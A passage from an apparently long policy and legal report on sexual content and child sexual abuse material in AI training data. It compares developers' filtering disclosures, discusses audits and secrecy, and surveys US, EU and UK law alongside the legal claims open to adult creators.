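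Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all develop image or video generators, did not tell Thorn how they deal with datasets that include both children and adult content. Thorn concluded that more companies need to address this, for text as well as for images, video and audio.

### Comparing the statements

The table combines the companies' answers to Thorn with OpenAI's other statements and the training data summary that xAI published in August 2026. A blank means the company did not address the subject in those documents. The table does not cover the training summaries that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also published under EU law.

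| Developer | Sexual images | Explicit text | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filters graphic sexual material from image-generation data | Filters "sexually explicit material", without specifying text | Removes it and reports confirmed cases |
| Google | | | Hash matching and classifiers |
| Meta | | | Filters images and videos, except from some sources |
| Anthropic | Had begun to filter crawled images | | Was setting up hash matching in early 2025 |
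| Mistral AI | Removes nudity | | Relies on its nudity filter |
| xAI | | | |

In the system card for GPT-4o, a document about the model's data, testing and safeguards, OpenAI said that it filtered its image-generation datasets for "graphic sexual material and CSAM". If the filter works well, it also separates children from adult content by removing the adult content. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said that it removes "sexually explicit material" during model training. At least for text, the removal was incomplete at some stage, since GPT-4o's vocabulary contains more than 200 Chinese tokens from pornographic spam.

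OpenAI has also changed how it describes its filters. In the GPT-5 system card, it said that it used classifiers to "help prevent" the use of harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. By August 2026, in a card for GPT-5.6, it had changed this to "help prevent or reduce". The newer wording is more accurate for any filter on a dataset of this size, but it could equally reflect a less strict filter. OpenAI has not published error rates that would show whether the filter became less strict.

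xAI's row is empty because the company describes its measures only in general terms. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), it says that it uses filtering, keyword rules and classifiers to avoid or remove content that may be illegal. It does not name CSAM or hash matching. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, had criticised an earlier version. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, the group wrote that xAI had listed no relevant measures against illegal content at all. The version with the three measures is dated five days later.

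OpenAI's equivalent document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists hash matching, but only among measures that "may" be included. AIAL objects to this kind of wording in other companies' summaries because readers cannot tell whether the developer took the step for the model in question.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs are missing from the table. Stability AI gave no answer on data in Thorn's survey, and the last filter it described in detail was the one for Stable Diffusion 2. Black Forest Labs has published a training data summary for FLUX.3. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment of such summaries, gave it a B for transparency, above the C+ for GPT-6 Astra and the C for Meta's Muse Image. The grades cover all training data, not sexual material in particular, but they suggest that signing the pledge has little to do with being open about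 data. AIAL could not find summaries for several FLUX.2 models, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3.1.

### Policies on adult output

A developer's rules about what users may generate are weak evidence of what it trained on. A model can write a sex scene after learning mostly from ordinary novels, and a company that bans users from making pornography, as Meta does, could still train on it.

OpenAI's clearest published rules concern minors. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) bans users from sexualising anyone under 18, including in fiction and role-play. Developers who use OpenAI's models to build tools for minors may not let those tools create sexually explicit or suggestive content. The statement does not cover what adults may generate about other adults. xAI has been more permissive, as its "spicy" mode shows.

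Neither OpenAI's nor xAI's 2026 summary identifies any data that supports adult output. OpenAI describes its text as general web content, reference works, technical documents and code, among other things. xAI lists pictures and videos from X, licensed images, users' interactions with Grok and "creator-sourced content", which may or may not include work by people who make adult content.

Both summaries also concern models that produce text, so they would not explain how an image generator learned to draw nudes. OpenAI has a separate summary for its GPT Images 2.0 model. AIAL lists summaries from xAI for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, but none for an image generator.

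The EU's template partly explains developers' silence about legal pornography. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must describe how they remove illegal content. Pornography made by consenting adults is generally legal, so a company can complete that part of the template without mentioning it.

The most useful disclosure for creators may be OpenAI's statement that it did not design its crawler to get around paywalls or enter password-protected pages. Both companies also use a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. These measures should keep out most paid pages and some large pirate sites, but not a video that a subscriber has reposted on an ordinary forum.

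A developer that wanted to offer adult content could license it from performers who agreed to training, and disclose that it had done so. If it built an image generator this way, it would have to leave children out of the dataset entirely to follow Thorn's advice. The developer might then need separate models for adult and general use, which would cost more but be easier to explain to performers and parents.

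### Who checks the promises

Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn has not "confirmed, investigated or audited" the information the companies gave it. Thorn says that the large companies report once a year and that CivitAI, Invoke and Metaphysic report quarterly.

Thorn would also be an awkward auditor, because it sells detection tools to the industry, and an auditor should not depend for sales on the companies it audits. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier and its library of hashes. That does not make Thorn's criticism unreliable, and it has been fairly blunt about what the companies lack, including outside evaluation.

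The principles set no penalty for breaking them, so a signatory that stopped filtering its data would probably lose little unless a journalist, a former employee or a court found out. The indirect consequences could be greater, because a company that misrepresented its safeguards might face consumer-protection claims, and plaintiffs could cite the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer does. The teenagers suing xAI already argue that it ignored standard industry safeguards.

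The European Commission's AI Office can order a developer to correct its training data summary, but the Commission will not audit the content itself, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. AIAL can grade only the documents, so a detailed but false summary could score well.

Developers do accept outside audits in other areas. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same auditors could examine training data if the companies let them. Thorn has led work on an international standard for child safety in AI, which would give auditors more precise criteria than the pledge does. The group drafting the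 standard voted in September 2025 to put the text to a ballot.

An audit need not expose anyone to abuse images. The developer could compute hashes for a random sample of its files, and a body such as NCMEC or C3P could compare them with its list and review any matches. For lawful sexual material, the auditor could run a classifier on the sample, have people check some of the results, and publish an estimated share with a margin of error. The auditor could also repeat the scan on files that had passed the company's filter to show how much the filter misses.

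### Reasons for secrecy

Developers reply that publishing details of their data could help abusers or reveal trade secrets. Some details could indeed help abusers. A list of web addresses where a scan had found CSAM would show people where to find abuse images, which is why LAION removed millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones. Someone who knew exactly how a classifier worked could alter pictures to get past it. If a developer disclosed that it had left both sexual material and images of children in an open model's training data, offenders would know which model to download.

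None of this justifies withholding totals, which don't help anyone find a picture. LAION and Amazon have published theirs. CommonPool's makers and Stability AI have published their filter thresholds, so outsiders can see how cautious the filters were. Mistral chose not to give Thorn any accuracy figures for its classifiers, while Metaphysic gave an approximate figure for its sexual-content detector.

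Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold the full composition of a dataset. Companies spend heavily on choosing and cleaning data, and a competitor could copy a good mixture. The developers with AIAL's highest grades, such as Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus, are mostly smaller and more committed to openness, so disclosure may hurt them less. But disclosing the share of sexual images in a dataset, or the number of CSAM matches, would hardly help a rival build a better model.

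Companies have another reason for secrecy: disclosure invites lawsuits. A film studio that found its website in a list of sources could sue, and a performer could ask what had happened to her videos. Allowing such challenges is also one of the main purposes of disclosure. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that privacy watchdogs cannot assess whether a model may have been trained on sensitive data if developers withhold this information.

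An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could examine the sources, thresholds and scan records, and publish only the findings. That would protect a developer's methods and keep web addresses away from offenders, but a performer would still not learn whether her work was in the data. For that, the developer would need to offer a private search service where she could submit fingerprints of her own videos and see whether any matched.

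## Laws on sexual material in training data

Anyone who audits training data may end up possessing CSAM, which is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and EU countries. These jurisdictions also have laws on sexual images of adults, but most of these laws target people who publish images, and few clearly cover a company that copies images to train a model.

| Stage | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
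|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Ban on knowingly possessing CSAM; no general federal privacy law | Ban on possessing CSAM; strict rules on data about sex life | Much the same as the EU |
| Checking it | No duty to search; many companies must report CSAM they find | No general duty to search | No general duty to search; power to protect authorised testers of AI models |
| Disclosing it | Summary required in California | Public summary, including measures against illegal content | No general duty |
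| Releasing a model | No general federal duty to test | Ban on nudify apps and AI-made CSAM since 2 December 2026 | New offence for models made to produce CSAM, not in force in late August 2026 |

### Collecting

US federal law punishes people who knowingly possess CSAM. A developer that downloads billions of files without knowing that a few are illegal has therefore probably not committed this offence. The developer faces more legal risk if it has reason to suspect particular files, because US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

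Section 2257 of the federal criminal code requires producers of pornography to check performers' identity documents and keep records of their names and dates of birth. It covers people who film or publish the material. A developer that only copies a finished film for training is probably not a producer, so it can train on the film without asking for the records.

Federal law does even less about ordinary photographs of children. The main children's privacy statute, COPPA, regulates what online services collect from children under 13, so it doesn't stop a crawler from copying a birthday picture that a parent posted.

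In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any picture of an identifiable person. A developer needs a legal basis to use the picture, and usually relies on its own "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the person shown. A child's interests count for more than an adult's.

The GDPR goes further for data about someone's sex life or sexual orientation, banning its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the data. It is arguable whether a pornographic film counts as such data. It shows sex, but a developer could say that a staged scene reveals a performer's work and not her private life. The EU's Court of Justice has read the category broadly, to include facts from which a person's sex life can be inferred. In a 2023 case about Meta, it also held that if a company collects sensitive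 and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban can cover the whole set. If applied strictly, this ruling would make almost any large web crawl unlawful unless an exception covered it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to keep it out.

The exception for public data applies differently to a creator's work depending on where she posted it. A creator who posts a free promotional picture on an open page has arguably made it public herself, but she has not made her paid video public if a subscriber leaks it.

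The UK kept these rules largely unchanged when it left the EU, but its courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the Court of Justice.

### Checking

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. But the section explicitly exempts them from searching for it. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If the law forced companies to search users' files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the police and try to have the evidence thrown out. This objection is weaker for compulsory scans of crawled data, since nobody has much expectation of privacy on a public web page.

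Under the present rule, a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise a developer against scanning its training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If a scan finds any, the developer must report it and can no longer say it did not know. The possession law has a defence for someone who promptly destroys or reports the images, but only if they had fewer than three, so a dataset builder who found 100 matches could not use it.

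The reporting duty covers providers of communication and computing services, which would include many AI companies, but it may not cover a university laboratory or a non-profit that only assembles datasets. A provider that reports material must keep it for a year, whereas LAION said that European law required it to delete the abuse data immediately. An international project could therefore face conflicting legal requirements for the same files.

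The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, the bill whose press release cited the misread NCMEC figure, would deal with part of this problem. U.S. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it in July 2025. It would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets built with web crawlers or scrapers. Courts would have to dismiss lawsuits against developers and data collectors over screening that followed the framework. The protection would not apply to intentional misconduct, gross negligence or reckless disregard of a substantial risk, among other exceptions.

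The bill's shield covers only lawsuits over "detecting, removing, or reporting" CSAM, so a survivor could still sue a company for training on her images. It refers to causes of action, which normally means civil claims, and the bill does not change the crime of possession. The shield also protects only developers who offer an AI system commercially and people who specialise in preparing training data. It might not protect an outside researcher such as David Thiel, who found the abuse images in LAION-5B.

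The bill's text is not limited to known images, although Senator Cornyn describes the framework as a way to screen for known CSAM. If NIST included new images in the framework, companies would need classifiers and people to check the results. Those people would most need protection from prosecution. Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

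Britain has focused on the testing of AI models, which can involve generating CSAM. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that criminal liability kept developers from doing this testing, so authorities could act only after offenders had created the images. A government paper for the UK Parliament gave the same reason for changing the law: "Developers cannot identify when safeguards fail".

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) let a minister create defences for authorised testers who check whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, or whether it can be used for that purpose. The original plan covered only generators of child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened the plan in November 2025 to include extreme pornography and non-consensual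 intimate images.

The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once the minister has made regulations and then authorised that tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaches of the conditions punishable by a fine. While the bill was still before Parliament, DIGIT prematurely reported that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms to run tests.

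The British power is also of little use to someone who wants to scan a dataset, because searching pictures for CSAM does not in itself test whether a technology can create it. The Act does cover activities "in connection with" a test, so an authorised tester might be allowed to examine a model's training data as part of one. Otherwise an auditor must rely on older defences. One protects people with a "legitimate reason" for possessing an image, but English courts have treated deliberate downloading as the more serious act of "making" one, for which the defences are narrower. The American bill, by contrast, would protect some people who scan data but nobody who tests a model by generating images.

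EU law requires member countries to punish people who possess child sexual abuse material "without right". This wording lets countries make exceptions, for example for scientific work, so a researcher or auditor working in several countries would need to check the law in each.

An auditor looking only for known images can avoid much of the risk by never handling the pictures, as Thiel and LAION did. A safe harbour for finding unknown images would have to let someone look at them, so it would be sensible to limit it to named organisations with secure systems and a duty to report.

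The UK permits testing but does not require it. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls in December for compulsory independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

### Disclosing

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI offered to people in the state must publish a summary of their datasets. It must cover, among other things, the sources, the kinds of data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The summary need not cover sexual content, CSAM scans or consent, so a company could comply without revealing whether it trained on pornography. The law sets no penalty of its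 own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, wherever they trained the models. Besides the measures against illegal content described earlier, the summary must list the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10% by amount of content. A performer could learn from this list that a developer had crawled a large pornography site, but not whether the developer took her videos. A small forum with leaked pictures might not be listed. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

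The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form on which developers describe how they detect unsuitable data, with CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery among the examples. Developers keep the form private, but regulators can request it. It covers more of what a victim would want to know than the public summary does, but victims have no right to see it. Developers who follow the code also promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their crawlers off recognised piracy sites. When the code appeared in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither made these promises.

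The UK has no comparable duty. People there can ask a developer what personal data it holds about them, but the public has no general right to learn what a model was trained on.

### Releasing a model

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned nudify apps and the use of AI to produce CSAM, under an amendment that took effect in July. The ban applies to what a system does, so a developer cannot comply just by showing that its training data was clean. Training on a dataset full of leaked pornography does not breach it if the resulting model produces neither nudified images nor CSAM.

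The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply something "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and a company's managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, for example by training them on abuse images, and "will not criminalise AI developers". It also mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Such models were still legal when the government published the factsheet in May, although the images they produced were illegal.

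Developers normally fall outside the offence because they build models for general use, but it does not exempt them by name. A careless company that trained a general model on CSAM would not commit this offence, though it might commit others. The Act also covers making or supplying "information in electronic form", so it could plausibly apply to a dataset that an offender assembled to train an abuse model. A site that hosts users' models is not liable for a file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

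The Act separately bans the making and supply of nudify tools, according to the government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

US federal law has no general requirement to test a model for these risks before release. No court appears to have decided whether a model that has memorised an abuse image legally contains it. The federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which could describe such a model.

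European courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. In the same month a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither case concerned sexual images, but the Munich ruling would be more useful to a creator who wanted a model withdrawn.

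### AI-made images kept at home

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a charge that Steven Anderegg possessed AI-generated child abuse images at home (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse Anderegg, a software engineer, of using Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sending some to a minor. He still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and sending them to a minor.

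The judges relied on three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allows the government to ban home possession of abuse images of real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected arguments for banning virtual images that were much like the government's arguments against Anderegg. The government conceded that Anderegg's images did not show a real child and could not be linked to one, so the judges applied *Stanley*.

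The ruling gives AI developers little protection. It does not apply to real abuse images in a dataset, and it concerns a person's home, not a company's servers. It does not help people who test models either, because the ban on producing such images still applies.

In a later case, prosecutors might argue that a model's output was connected to real victims because the model had learned from real abuse images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) regards CSAM in a model's training data as harm built into the tool. It also argues that synthetic images make it harder for police to identify children in danger, and may draw some people into offending. The first argument is the most useful to prosecutors, because *Osborne* rests on protecting real children. But they would have to link the generated images to the children in the training data, which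 is very hard when a model has learned from billions of files.

The judges expressed "some concerns" about the lines the older cases drew but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In Britain, possessing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal, even at home.

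### What an adult creator can claim

Suppose a woman films herself for her subscription page, a subscriber posts the video on a forum, and a developer trains a model on that copy. In the United States, her best claim against the developer is usually for copyright infringement, subject to the registration rules and the unsettled question of fair use described earlier.

A subscription creator's privacy claims are weaker. Since 2022, US federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent, for their actual losses or $150,000. But the law excludes commercial pornography unless someone used force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion to produce it. The creator therefore probably can't use it, even against a subscriber who discloses her images. A woman who was tricked into filming, as prosecutors allege happened in the Czech Casting case, could sue under it.

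Someone whose private picture leaked is also in a better position. She could sue the person who posted it, and perhaps whoever published a dataset containing it, if they knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored the possibility. But a developer that trains on the picture without showing it to anyone has arguably not disclosed it.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The crime does not cover what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting, which leaves out much of a creator's work. The Act's removal procedure is broader. Since May 2026, platforms that host user content have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A site where users upload datasets might qualify as such a platform. But the Act gives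 victims no right to sue, and it does not apply to a developer's private collection.

A studio performer who has signed away her copyright has very little recourse in the United States against a developer that trains on her films. State laws on the use of a person's likeness may help if a model produces recognisable pictures of her, but they generally do not address training when her likeness does not appear in the output.

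Two Senate proposals would strengthen some of these claims. According to the National Law Review, one from 2025 would let people sue over the use of their copyrightable works to train language models, possibly for triple damages. That would help writers of erotica more than performers, unless the law also covered image and video models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes another that would exclude AI training from fair use and let copyright owners subpoena developers to learn which works they had used. The subpoena could solve creators' current problem of proving that their work was used, but only if they own the copyright.

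In the EU, a performer has rights over her personal data regardless of who owns the film. She can ask a developer whether it holds her pictures, object to their use, demand deletion and claim compensation, including for distress. She can also complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit. This is the biggest advantage of the European system for performers, but the rights are hard to use in practice. The developer may reply that it cannot find her among billions of files, and a company based outside Europe may dispute that the GDPR applies to its scraping.

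Deleting one person's pictures would not change a model already trained on them, but the EU's data-protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that a regulator could, as a last resort, order a developer to erase an unlawfully built model. Erasure would be a severe penalty for using one person's pictures, so it is more likely where a developer has deliberately collected intimate images of many people.

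A creator whose work was leaked also has an argument under EU copyright law. Developers may generally copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Copying a pirated version from a forum arguably does not count as lawful access. The opt-out is of little use to her because she does not control the forum's settings. Research organisations have a wider exception, which a Hamburg court applied in 2024 when it rejected a photographer's copyright claim against LAION.

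In the UK she has similar data-protection rights, and could sue the subscriber for misusing private information. UK copyright law restricts commercial data mining more than EU law does, but this helps her only if the developer copied the video in the UK. Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds remedies for intimate images, including a duty on platforms to remove them within 48 hours. It also lets courts order offenders to delete the images, though this power was not in force in late August. Such an order requires a conviction, so a creator could not use it against a developer that had committed no offence.

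The Act may eventually make some pictures safer to license. By late April 2027, the government must review how online services check the age and consent of people in pornography, and ministers can then require such checks. They can also make rules for what happens when a performer withdraws consent. These duties would apply to sites that publish the material. A developer would not have to check with the site before copying a film, and a performer who withdrew consent would still have to pursue the developer separately.
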